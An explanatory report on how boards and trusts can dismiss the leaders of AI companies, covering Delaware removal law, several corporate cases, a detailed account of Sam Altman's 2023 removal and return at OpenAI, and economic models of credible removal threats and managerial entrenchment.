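# How AI companies can remove their leaders without falling apart

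## Who can dismiss the head of an AI company

Removing the head of a company means using a legal right to dismiss its chief executive, or the directors above the chief executive. At most companies, the owners value that right because it protects their money. At some companies that develop advanced AI, a board, a trust or a foundation holds the right partly so that safety can prevail over profit. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes two such arrangements. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint and remove four of the seven directors.

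The *removing body* is the board, trust, foundation or class of shareholders that can legally dismiss a leader or the directors above that leader. Its power matters because chief executives decide a good deal about risk. Under OpenAI's safety framework, for instance, the chief executive or a designated stand-in decides whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back four days later, so the legal right to dismiss a leader evidently doesn't ensure that the dismissal will last. That right depends mostly on ordinary company law, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the law of Delaware, the US state where many American companies incorporate.

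### Three positions, often one person

The person at the top of a company may hold three different positions, and can lose one while keeping the others. A chief executive is an officer who runs the business day to day. A director sits on the board, which manages the business or oversees the people who do. A controlling shareholder has enough votes to decide who sits on the board. *Directors and Officers*, the part of the Delaware Code on corporate boards and executives, defines control for its rules on conflicts of interest. Either a majority of the votes or a right to choose most of the board is enough. Under the second test, a trust or foundation could count as controlling while owning hardly any of the company. Even a third of the votes can be enough if the holder also has managerial authority and the combination works like a majority.

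Eldon Klaassen had been chief executive and majority shareholder of Allegro Development Corporation since its founding in 1984, and he also sat on its board. From 2007 the company missed its financial projections, and two senior executives resigned, citing difficulty working with him. In 2012 the board replaced him as chief executive at a regular meeting. According to *Klaassen v. Allegro Dev. Corp*, a summary of the later appeal by the law firm Potter Anderson, he helped his successor settle in and waited about seven months to sue. The Delaware Supreme Court held that by then his conduct amounted to accepting the dismissal.

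Klaassen was still the majority shareholder, though. Laster, the trial judge, records Klaassen's claim to have used his votes to remove two directors and fill the empty seats. A founder dismissed by the board keeps his shares and may be able to use them to replace the directors.

### The chain of removal

In a Delaware company, shareholders elect and remove directors, and directors appoint and dismiss officers, including the chief executive.

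Section 141(k) of the Delaware General Corporation Law governs how shareholders remove directors. By default, the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote in board elections can remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. Removal for cause is allowed only on listed grounds, while removal without cause needs no reason. There are two exceptions. On a classified board, where only some directors come up for election each year, shareholders need cause unless the charter (the founding document filed with the state) provides otherwise. Under cumulative voting, which lets minority shareholders put all their votes on one candidate, a minority large enough to elect a director can also block that director's removal without cause, unless the whole board is being removed.

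Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in business disputes, has held companies to these exceptions. VAALCO told shareholders they could remove its directors only for cause, although it had neither a classified board nor cumulative voting. Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates For-Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified Boards* (2016) reports that the court struck down this restriction in December 2015. In January 2017, the court also struck down a bylaw, an internal company rule, that required more than a simple majority of shares to remove a director, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *Frechter v. Zier* reports.

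The provision on share classes probably matters more for AI companies. A charter may give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and may give those directors more votes than their colleagues. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. A founder with most of the ordinary votes therefore cannot remove, without cause, directors whom a trust has elected through its own class of shares. But the shareholders as a whole still seem able to remove such a director for cause, and section 141 does not define cause.

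Directors cannot remove one another, a long-established rule that the Court of Chancery restated in 2010, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. A dismissed chief executive therefore normally stays on the board until shareholders act, unless the bylaws tie the seat to the job. OpenAI was an exception in 2023. Its nonprofit board had no shareholders above it, and the directors who dismissed Altman also removed their chair, Greg Brockman, according to Confino (2023), *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*.

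The statute is much less detailed about officers. Section 142 leaves the choice of officers and the length of their terms to the bylaws or the board, and doesn't specify how to remove them. In 2014 John Gorman, who could vote most of the shares of a financial firm called Westech Capital, tried to use this gap by amending the firm's bylaws so that shareholders could dismiss officers directly. He then used the new rule to remove the chief executive and appoint himself.

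In *Gorman v. Salamone*, Vice Chancellor Noble (2015) struck down a bylaw that let shareholders dismiss officers. He reasoned that deciding who runs the company is a substantive business decision, and among the most important a board makes. In his view, a majority shareholder who wants a different chief executive should use his votes to change the board. Noble also warned that shareholders could install one officer, the board could replace that officer with another, and nothing would stop the cycle. The ruling concerned a bylaw, but a charter can reserve the power for shareholders, according to Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone*. So if the designers of an AI company want a trust that holds shares to be able to dismiss the chief executive without first replacing directors, they should write that power into the charter.

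A majority of the directors present at a valid meeting can dismiss the chief executive, unless the charter or bylaws demand more. On a board of seven, four directors make a quorum, so three votes can be enough. The directors have to meet because a board can act in writing only if every director consents, and the chief executive is often a director. They don't have to announce their plans before a regular meeting. Before a special meeting, which is held outside the normal schedule, they probably have to give the other directors notice of the agenda. Cleary Gottlieb's *Terminating the CEO* reads the Klaassen appeal this way, though the Supreme Court did not have to decide the point.

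Shareholders have twice changed who runs Market Basket, a New England grocery chain. Its chief executive, Arthur Demoulas, told his directors in 2012 that there was "only one boss in the company". In June 2014 a relative switched sides and gave a rival branch of the family a majority of the shares. That branch replaced two directors, and the new board majority dismissed him for withholding information from it. After a long walkout and customer boycott, he and his three sisters bought out the rival branch for $1.6 billion, and he returned.

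Then the sisters, who together held about 60% of the shares, lost patience with him as well. Over about five years they added three independent directors, who gave him a written list of governance concerns in August 2024. In spring 2025 they suspended him after hearing that his lieutenants were preparing another walkout. They dismissed him after mediation failed.

In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, Laster (2026) upheld the suspension and the dismissal. He applied the business judgment rule, under which a court presumes that independent directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis, and asks little more than whether their decision was rational. Demoulas proved that he was a good operator, but this did not change the outcome. Goodwin (2026) concludes from the case, in *There's Only One Boss*, that a board does not have to give a chief executive special warning that it is about to act,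 as long as it does not actively deceive him. An independent board therefore faces low legal obstacles to dismissing a chief executive.

### What public benefit status changes

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both *public benefit corporations* (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. PBC status does not change who can dismiss directors or officers. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, ordinary corporate law applies to a PBC except where the special rules differ, and those rules do not cover removal.

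Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must weigh outsiders' interests for their own sake, whereas directors of an ordinary company may consider them only so far as this serves the shareholders financially. The law treats PBC directors as having met their duties if their decision on how to balance these interests against the shareholders' was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that dismissed a highly profitable chief executive because his plans endangered the public would have a good answer to shareholders who sued over the lost value.

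Courts have decided few cases on the directors of public benefit corporations (PBCs), so how they would judge a board that dismisses a leader is still partly guesswork. The first ruling on PBC directors' duties in a change of control came in July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was short of cash and accepted a rescue from two existing lenders. The lenders could convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the company's last funding round. Other shareholders sued. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that the court declined to hold the directors to the usual duty to seek the best price. It dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs had attacked only the financial side of the decision. The case concerned a financing, so applying the ruling to a leader's dismissal would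 extend it, though not very far.

In the MPower deal, the lenders gained the right to name seven directors, a majority, and the company needed their consent to hire or fire managers. A company that badly needs money can sign away the power to choose its own leader, and PBC status did not prevent that here.

The PBC form also gives the public no way to force a dismissal. Directors owe no duty to the people whom the public benefit is supposed to help. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must together hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Investors in a sizable listed AI company can easily meet this threshold, since $2 million would be a tiny stake. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.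 Since 2020, Delaware has also let companies give up PBC status without the supermajority vote previously required.

### Removal for safety, and collapse

A *safety-motivated removal* is the dismissal of a leader because the removing body thinks that person's conduct makes the company's AI work dangerous or its oversight ineffective. Klaassen's dismissal at Allegro was the more familiar kind, for poor results. Dismissal for misconduct rests on things the leader has already done, such as fraud or harassment. A power struggle is about who ends up in charge. Noble concluded, for example, that Gorman, who had appointed himself, was trying to gain power over Westech through his bylaw.

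Real cases mix these motives. The 2025 dismissal at Market Basket had a family feud behind it, but it also comes close to the second half of the definition, because the business was doing well and the directors objected to a chief executive who would not let them oversee him. At OpenAI, an independent review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. That does not quite settle how to classify it, because a board cannot oversee a chief executive if it cannot trust what he tells it. A rough test is whether the removing body would have kept the leader if the danger or obstruction had been absent and everything else had been the same.

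A board that dismisses a leader over safety should expect less support from investors and staff than one that acts on poor results or proven misconduct. When results are poor, investors often want a change themselves, and after proven misconduct, staff can at least see why the leader had to go. But a leader dismissed over safety may be making both groups rich, and the harm that worries the board may not have happened yet. Some of the evidence may also be too sensitive to publish.

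If enough people turn against the decision, the result is *institutional collapse*. This means that the company loses too many staff, or too much capital or computing supply, to continue its work, or that the removing body has to reverse its decision to prevent this. The clearest sign is the return of the dismissed leader. Outsiders can also look at the share of staff who leave or commit in writing to leave, the funding that investors withdraw, and the supplies, especially computing, that vendors cut off.

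Market Basket in 2014 had most of these signs. Employees walked out for weeks, many suppliers refused to fill orders, and eventually all the stores closed. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy before Demoulas returned. At OpenAI, where by Confino's account more than 700 of roughly 750 employees threatened in writing to quit, the reversal came before any mass departure. It still counts as collapse under the definition, because the board could no longer use its power. No fixed percentage of departures marks the threshold, because a company may survive losing a third of its sales force more easily than losing the few dozen people who know how to train its main model.

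### The design problem

The rules for removing an AI company's leader can make dismissal too easy or too hard. If a bare majority of a small board can dismiss the chief executive at any time and for any reason, a few people acting on bad information can remove a good leader. Anyone who wants control of the company also needs to win over only those few people, and at Market Basket in 2014 winning over one relative was enough.

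If the rules allow dismissal only on narrow grounds, by a large majority and after a long procedure, the leader can ignore the board at little risk. A long procedure is also dangerous if the leader is a controlling shareholder, who may use the time to replace the directors before they vote.

A different majority requirement or a better list of grounds for removal would not obviously have helped the directors of Market Basket in 2014 or OpenAI in 2023. Both boards had the votes, but Market Basket's directors faced closed stores and OpenAI's faced a staff about to leave. A board can find its legal right to remove a leader unusable whether the rules make removal easy or hard. The rules therefore also have to provide for the days after the vote, when somebody must run the company and its staff, investors and suppliers decide whether to stay.

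## The removal and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a commercial arm in 2019 to raise the money that training large models required. Under that structure, which OpenAI replaced in 2025, the nonprofit's board controlled both. In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, who had no job at OpenAI and held no shares in it, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

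*Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document ending Altman's employment on 16 November. The document made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, *interim leader*, meaning that she would run the company while the board looked for a permanent chief executive. The next day the four announced that Altman "was not consistently candid" with the board.

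### How four directors came to vote

The journalist Karen Hao interviewed about 260 people for her book *Empire of AI*. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, retells her account of the months before the vote. The directors had no steady source of information inside OpenAI. They relied on what Altman told them and on people they happened to know, and the office hours at which staff could talk to directors had lapsed during the pandemic. Toner later testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much.

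Two senior people then began to complain about Altman. Murati had already written a list of grievances in September 2022, apparently for Altman, about constantly changing priorities and "chaos and churn". By Hao's account, Murati later told Toner that Altman promised different things to different people. In one case, Murati and Sutskever had agreed how to divide work between Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another research leader. Murati asked Altman to keep to the agreement when he spoke to Pachocki, but she said Pachocki came away with a different story.

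Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for longer than the board knew. In October 2025, he testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, had brought against the company. In the part published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that he had considered removal for at least a year but that it "was not feasible" earlier. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which he got after a series of board members left.

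The directors considered steps short of dismissal. Toner suggested giving Altman specific targets and judging him after 12 months. Sutskever objected that Altman would meet the targets and keep managing people the same way. They also discussed removing Brockman from the board.

A quarrel over Toner's seat seems to have hardened their views. She had co-written a paper that said the release of ChatGPT increased competitive pressure, and contrasted it with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. Altman thought that such criticism from a director hurt the company. Hao writes that Altman told Sutskever that Toner should go, and said that another director agreed. Sutskever asked that director, who denied it and had not read the paper. Four votes were enough to remove a director. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had three, and Sutskever has testified that at one point he did support removing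 Toner. The other director's support could therefore have decided whether she stayed.

The independent directors then asked Sutskever to write a memo, which ran to 52 pages. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email, and only to the independent directors, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions he would "find a way to make them disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

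The four kept their plan secret for the same reason. They believed that Murati already handled much of the daily work, that OpenAI could run without Altman, and that its reputation would attract a good successor. On the evening of 16 November they told Murati by video. According to Hao, she accepted the interim post and was confident she could explain the change to the other executives and to Microsoft.

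### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November, Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when Sutskever told him on a video call that he was being fired and that the announcement was about to appear. The four also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned as president the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed reports that three more people had left, including Pachocki. About two hours after the announcement, Murati chaired an all-staff meeting and read out an employee's question about whether a specific incident had led to the decision. Sutskever replied that he could not give details.

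The following day, or possibly on Sunday, the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers. Sutskever did not know which company had approached the other. He recalled a proposal for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership, and a call on which Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, sounded excited but raised practical obstacles. He opposed the idea. The other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, but the talks ended almost immediately.

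Around the same time, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would go against its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner answering that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

Meanwhile, the directors were negotiating with Altman, who complained in a text that they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". Field describes 78 texts that Altman and Murati exchanged between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was looking for a board "configuration" that everyone could accept, and that Altman and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had turned it down. At one point Altman offered to walk away if that would help. By then Murati had rehired him on her own authority, and she told him that D'Angelo knew. The board issued a statement standing by its decision, and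 Murati told Nadella that she was not putting her name on it.

The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

On Monday 20 November Altman and Brockman had jobs waiting at Microsoft, and Nadella offered a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. Microsoft would also match their pay, according to Fortune (2024). More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft; Field puts the number of signatures above 750. The signatories objected to the way the directors had dismissed Altman and to their replacing Murati. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too, three days after he had told Altman of the dismissal. That Monday morning Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were "close to having the board resign".

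The staff had a financial stake in the outcome as well as loyalty to Altman. OpenAI was preparing to let employees sell shares at a price that, according to news reports, valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft's offer made it much easier to leave, and staying behind became less attractive as more employees signed the letter.

On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-CEO of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on the board. Altman rejoined it in March 2024. Sutskever left OpenAI that May and Murati that September, and both started AI companies.

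### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that the company did not publish the report itself.

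WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. According to the summary, the directors were not acting on worries about whether the products were safe or secure, how fast OpenAI was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told customers and investors. It found that the directors' public announcement had described their reasons accurately. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They had moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

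The new board then declared full confidence in Altman and Brockman. It also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy. Toner and McCauley were not satisfied. Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) quotes a joint statement in which they said they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and "resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

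The review's findings on procedure deserve a good deal of weight, because they reflect badly on the old board and its own members mostly agree with them. Sutskever has said that the process was "rushed". The review deserves somewhat less weight on the merits of the removal, because the committee that commissioned it belonged to a board formed as part of Altman's return, and outsiders have only the company's summary. However, Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers.

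### The evidence from Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its founding as a charity. He wanted damages and the reversal of its conversion to a for-profit company. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind the judge, took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and threw the case out, according to Michigan Public (2026). She said she had been ready to "dismiss on the spot", Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Musk announced an appeal, and Free Press Journal notes that the verdict did not establish that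 OpenAI had acted lawfully.

The court never decided whether the directors had good reason to dismiss Altman. But several of the people involved testified under oath in the case, and their testimony includes much that OpenAI's summary leaves out.

Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* reports that Toner testified that no single event led to the dismissal. She described a "pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. She also cited his manipulation of board processes and complaints from two members of his management team.

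Murati confirmed part of this. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her concern that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". But she also said that she had wanted him to stay. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024) reports that in March 2024, when newspapers first reported her role, she wrote to staff that she "fought the actions aggressively" and had only given the board feedback it asked for. This is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's testimony, reported in Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), that he had discussed Altman's removal with her "for a long time". They could both be telling the truth if she complained about Altman and listened while Sutskever talked of removing him, but never quite wanted it to happen.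 Even so, the directors had some reason to count her as an ally.

In June 2026 Mira Murati defended her conduct in an interview with Bloomberg. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), she said that she had to move fast once she realised the decision could be catastrophic, and that OpenAI would probably have disintegrated if she had not. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* adds that, in hindsight, she would have pushed harder for information, openness and a better transition plan.

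Toner thinks Murati helped cause the danger that Murati herself describes. Toner testified that Murati would not serve as interim leader unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not realise that her own support would do that. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see how things would turn out when her own choice would help decide it.

Neither woman can prove what would have happened otherwise. Brockman and three researchers left on the first day, before Murati had publicly taken a side, so the board would have lost some people whatever she did. Microsoft's offer did not depend on her either. But employees must have found it easier to sign a letter that the leader the board had chosen had signed first. If she had told them on Friday that she had raised some of these complaints herself, at least a few would probably have waited to hear more.

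### Was it about safety?

WilmerHale's finding and a good part of the sworn evidence contradict the view that the board acted out of fear of what OpenAI was building. The passages of Sutskever's memo that lawyers read to him are about lying and office politics, and Murati testified that her own concerns were "completely management related". Many people assumed in 2023 that fear was the reason, and Fortune (2024) still called the directors a "safety-first board" a year later.

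One episode does directly concern safety. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip that review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever had included what appears to be the same incident, involving GPT-4 Turbo, in his memo. He conceded in his deposition that he never knew whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

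The directors do not seem to have thought that a particular product was dangerous. The case for calling the removal safety-motivated rests on the other half of the definition, ineffective oversight, which is the reason they gave at the time. In their Sunday statement, they said that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability "to effectively supervise the company". Toner said much the same under oath more than two years later. WilmerHale listed several concerns that had not motivated the board, but obstruction of oversight was not among them, and the firm found the original announcement accurate. Its conclusion is therefore closer to Toner's account than the headlines suggested.

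Toner's proposal of targets and a 12-month trial suggests that she might have kept Altman if he had been just as difficult a manager but open with the directors. Sutskever might not have, since his complaint was largely about how Altman treated his executives. The dismissal probably counts as safety-motivated for some of the four directors and not for others, but the staff did not hear a safety case from any of them.

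### What failed, and what a written rule could have changed

The board's preparation is the part of the removal that a rule could most easily have improved. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. He had also written that Altman lost an earlier job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who had heard it from a colleague, Brad Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. In the memo he suggested several people the directors might want to interview. As far as he knew, nobody spoke to them. When a lawyer asked why he had not done so himself, he said that it "didn't occur" to him.

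OpenAI's bylaws could have required an outside inquiry, evidence from first-hand witnesses and a chance for the chief executive to respond before any vote to remove them. This would have given Altman time to organise against the directors, which is what Sutskever feared. The directors could have suspended him during the inquiry, as Market Basket's directors did with their chief executive in 2025. Suspension might have set off the same revolt, but the directors would have been asking the staff to wait for an inquiry, which is easier to accept than a final decision without one.

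The announcement was accurate but gave the staff almost no information, partly because the directors had to explain a pattern rather than an event, which is hard to do in a press release. They also depended on evidence from Murati, who in Toner's words seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her own role. A rule could require the body removing a leader to write down its reasons before the vote and give them to staff within a day. The four directors would then have had to ask Murati beforehand whether they could use what she had told them. If she had refused, they would have learned before the vote how weak their position was. But no rule can make reasons convincing, and some of the staff would have wanted Altman back however well the board had explained itself.

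A rule that only required the board to name a successor would have changed nothing, because the board named Murati in the same document that dismissed Altman. But she had accepted the job without accepting the decision. OpenAI's rules could have required her to confirm in writing that she had read the evidence and would carry out the decision. They could certainly have barred an interim leader from rehiring the dismissed one without a board vote. They could also have required the board to keep a second candidate in reserve. When Murati changed sides, the directors had to find an outsider over a weekend, and the staff held that against them too. Such rules could not have made her loyal, but they would have exposed her doubts earlier or limited what she could do about them.

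The board's timing is easier to defend than it first looks. Sutskever blamed the rush on the directors' inexperience, but they also had reason to fear losing their majority. If Toner had lost her seat, the remaining three would have outnumbered Altman and Brockman by one, and a single new director or change of mind could have ended that. A rule freezing the board's membership during an inquiry into the chief executive would have removed much of the pressure to act quickly. It would have helped less with events outside the boardroom, such as the staff's share sale. The directors could have waited until the sale was complete, or made sure it would go ahead without Altman, but a bylaw can't replace the judgement needed to make such decisions in a particular week.

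The board also lacked allies among the staff and at Microsoft. Sutskever had expected the employees not to "feel strongly either way". Microsoft, OpenAI's most important investor and its supplier of computing, had no board seat, and the four directors did not consult it in advance. Together the staff and Microsoft had what amounts to an *informal veto*, the ability to defeat a lawful removal by leaving or withholding support. Of the board's problems, this was the one that rules could have done least to solve, because OpenAI's bylaws bind only OpenAI. To stop Microsoft from hiring the whole staff, OpenAI would have needed a promise in the investment contract, and Microsoft had little reason to give one. The directors could have sounded out Nadella before the vote, but if he had told Altman, they would have lost the secrecy their plan depended on.

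### Wrong, or only unprepared?

WilmerHale concluded that the board acted within its discretion and that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal. Both can be true, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for many kinds of conduct that do not require dismissal.

The directors' main allegation has held up fairly well. Murati has repeated under oath that Altman deceived her, although she wanted him to stay and had no obvious reason to help the people who dismissed him. Sutskever regretted his part in the affair and signed the letter calling for Altman's return. But when a lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo incident, he said no. He did say he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

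In Altman's favour, he never had the chance to answer the charges before the vote, much of the evidence came through one person, and a later board with far more information chose unanimously to keep him. The staff's support is weaker evidence for him than it appears from the number who signed the letter, because most of them had not seen the evidence against him and many stood to lose money. That evidence probably justified a serious inquiry into Altman in the autumn of 2023. It is harder to say whether it justified dismissing him, because the directors never held the inquiry that might have settled the question.

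As Toner's remark about the mission implied, a board whose duty is to humanity rather than to shareholders might rightly accept the end of the company if the alternative were bad enough. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but not in these. Even on Toner's view, the end of OpenAI would have served the mission only if the work had ended too. But that Monday, nearly all of the staff had the option of continuing it under Altman at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors would have had no say.

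## When a threat of removal is credible

A removal power is *credible* if its holder has the legal right to dismiss a leader and would use it when the grounds arise, and the leader expects this. Any chief executive who watched OpenAI's board reverse itself in November 2023 has some reason to doubt a similar threat, even if the bylaws are clear.

A leader may misjudge whether the board is willing to remove them. If the leader doesn't believe that a board is ready to act, the board may end up dismissing someone whom a believable warning would have restrained. Even a board that would never act can restrain a leader who doesn't know this, at least until the leader tests it.

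### A rule for deciding

Suppose the directors think their chief executive is dangerous. Let L be the loss they expect if the leader stays, and D the disruption that removal causes, such as stalled work and departing staff. Let q be the probability that the removal holds. If it doesn't hold, the leader returns and the company faces both L and an added loss R, for instance because the directors who voted for removal lose their seats and nobody is left to check the leader.

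Doing nothing costs L. Removing the leader costs D for certain and, with probability 1 − q, both L and R as well. The board therefore does better to act when

qL > D + (1 − q)R

If L is 100, the disruption D is 20 and the damage from a reversal R is 60, the two sides are equal at q = 0.5, so the board should act only if it thinks the removal is more likely than not to hold. Halving both the disruption and the damage from a reversal lowers the required probability to about 0.31. In this example, halving only the damage from a reversal helps more than halving only the disruption, lowering the required probability to 0.38 rather than 0.44.

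A company can also try to raise q, but announcing that the decision is final may not be enough. Jensen Huang stepped down as head of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November 2026, during a controversy over his personal relationships, and returned on 23 November, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026). *Nvidia’s Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move* (Martin, 2026) notes that the board's new chair had ruled out his return five days before it happened. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Peck, 2026) reports that President Trump, who had no formal role in the company, had urged the directors to bring Huang back. The board may have changed its mind on the merits, since Huang had formally resigned and it said that talks with him had satisfied it of his "candor and ability". Still, directors who estimate q should also consider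 pressure from people other than their own staff and investors.

### Deterrence without dismissals

By the same rule, a board acts once the danger level L exceeds (D + (1 − q)R)/q. If a removal has even odds of holding, this threshold is 100 in the first example and 50 in the second. A leader who understands the board's position can run the company at a danger level of 90 in the first case without fearing removal, but has to stay below 50 in the second to keep the job. If the leader does so, the danger falls by almost half without the board dismissing anyone.

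A low dismissal rate is therefore hard to interpret, since it could mean that the threat works or that nobody believes it. Remesal (2018), in *How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?*, tried to separate these possibilities with a model of US listed companies in which investors restrain a chief executive through deferred pay and the threat of dismissal. He simulated what would happen if large companies with few independent directors could replace a chief executive as cheaply as large companies with more of them. The companies with few independent directors could cut incentive pay by 30%, because the threat of dismissal would restrain their chief executives more, while their dismissal rate would change relatively little.

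Lyman (2025), in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, found a similar result for North American companies. Economists call a leader *entrenched* when something other than merit protects them from dismissal. In Lyman's model, ending entrenchment would lower average pay by 9.1%, again because boards could rely more on the threat of dismissal.

Both results come from simulations of leaders who waste shareholders' money. An AI company would find it harder to make up for a weak threat of removal with incentive pay, because pay in shares rewards growth, which may be the source of the danger.

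### How leaders make themselves costly to replace

Leaders can raise D themselves. Shleifer and Vishny's *Management Entrenchment* (1989) describes a manager who decides how much of the company's money to invest in a business that the manager runs better than any likely successor would. Shareholders do best if the manager stops investing when one more dollar would earn back exactly one dollar. Just past that point, the company's value under the manager hardly changes, but its value under a successor falls, because the successor would get less out of the same assets. Further investment keeps widening the gap between the two values. The manager's pay and job security depend on that gap, so the manager invests too much.

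Shleifer and Vishny's example is a railroad chief who upgrades the railroad when shareholders would be better off with dividends. The argument applies best to investments that nobody can undo and to managers who own few shares, since a manager with a large stake would bear much of the loss.

Their account of informal promises seems closer to what happens at AI companies. A manager can win the loyalty of valuable employees by promising them promotions, money or freedom later. If the promise depends on the manager's personal reputation, the employees have a reason to leave when the manager does. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that the manager "will make sure that his departure is disruptive". They cite Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if its chief executive, his friend Steve Ross, left.

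The same reasoning explains why a company's share price can jump when an executive dies suddenly, even though dismissing that executive would have hurt shareholders. The relationships stay with the company when an executive dies, but a dismissed executive can take them elsewhere, as Altman nearly did. A company can reduce this risk by putting important promises, such as research budgets or the right to sell shares, into contracts in its own name, because those contracts remain in force after the leader leaves.

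A leader can also influence who sits on the board. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models the directors and the chief executive as bargaining, openly or tacitly, over who will fill vacant seats. In the model, the chief executive's bargaining power comes from seeming more able than the possible successors, so success leads to a less independent board.

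Graham, Kim and Leary (2017), in *CEO Power and Board Dynamics*, tested this on data from 1918 to 2011. Boards became more independent in the year a new chief executive arrived, and less independent with each year they stayed. That fits the bargaining explanation, although companies may also see less need to monitor a leader who has done well for years. At an AI company, the leader would have the most bargaining power just after a run of successful models, which could also be when the models are becoming more dangerous. A trust or foundation that appoints directors can keep the leader out of this bargaining, as long as it doesn't rely on the leader to suggest candidates.

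### Why boards rarely dismiss chief executives

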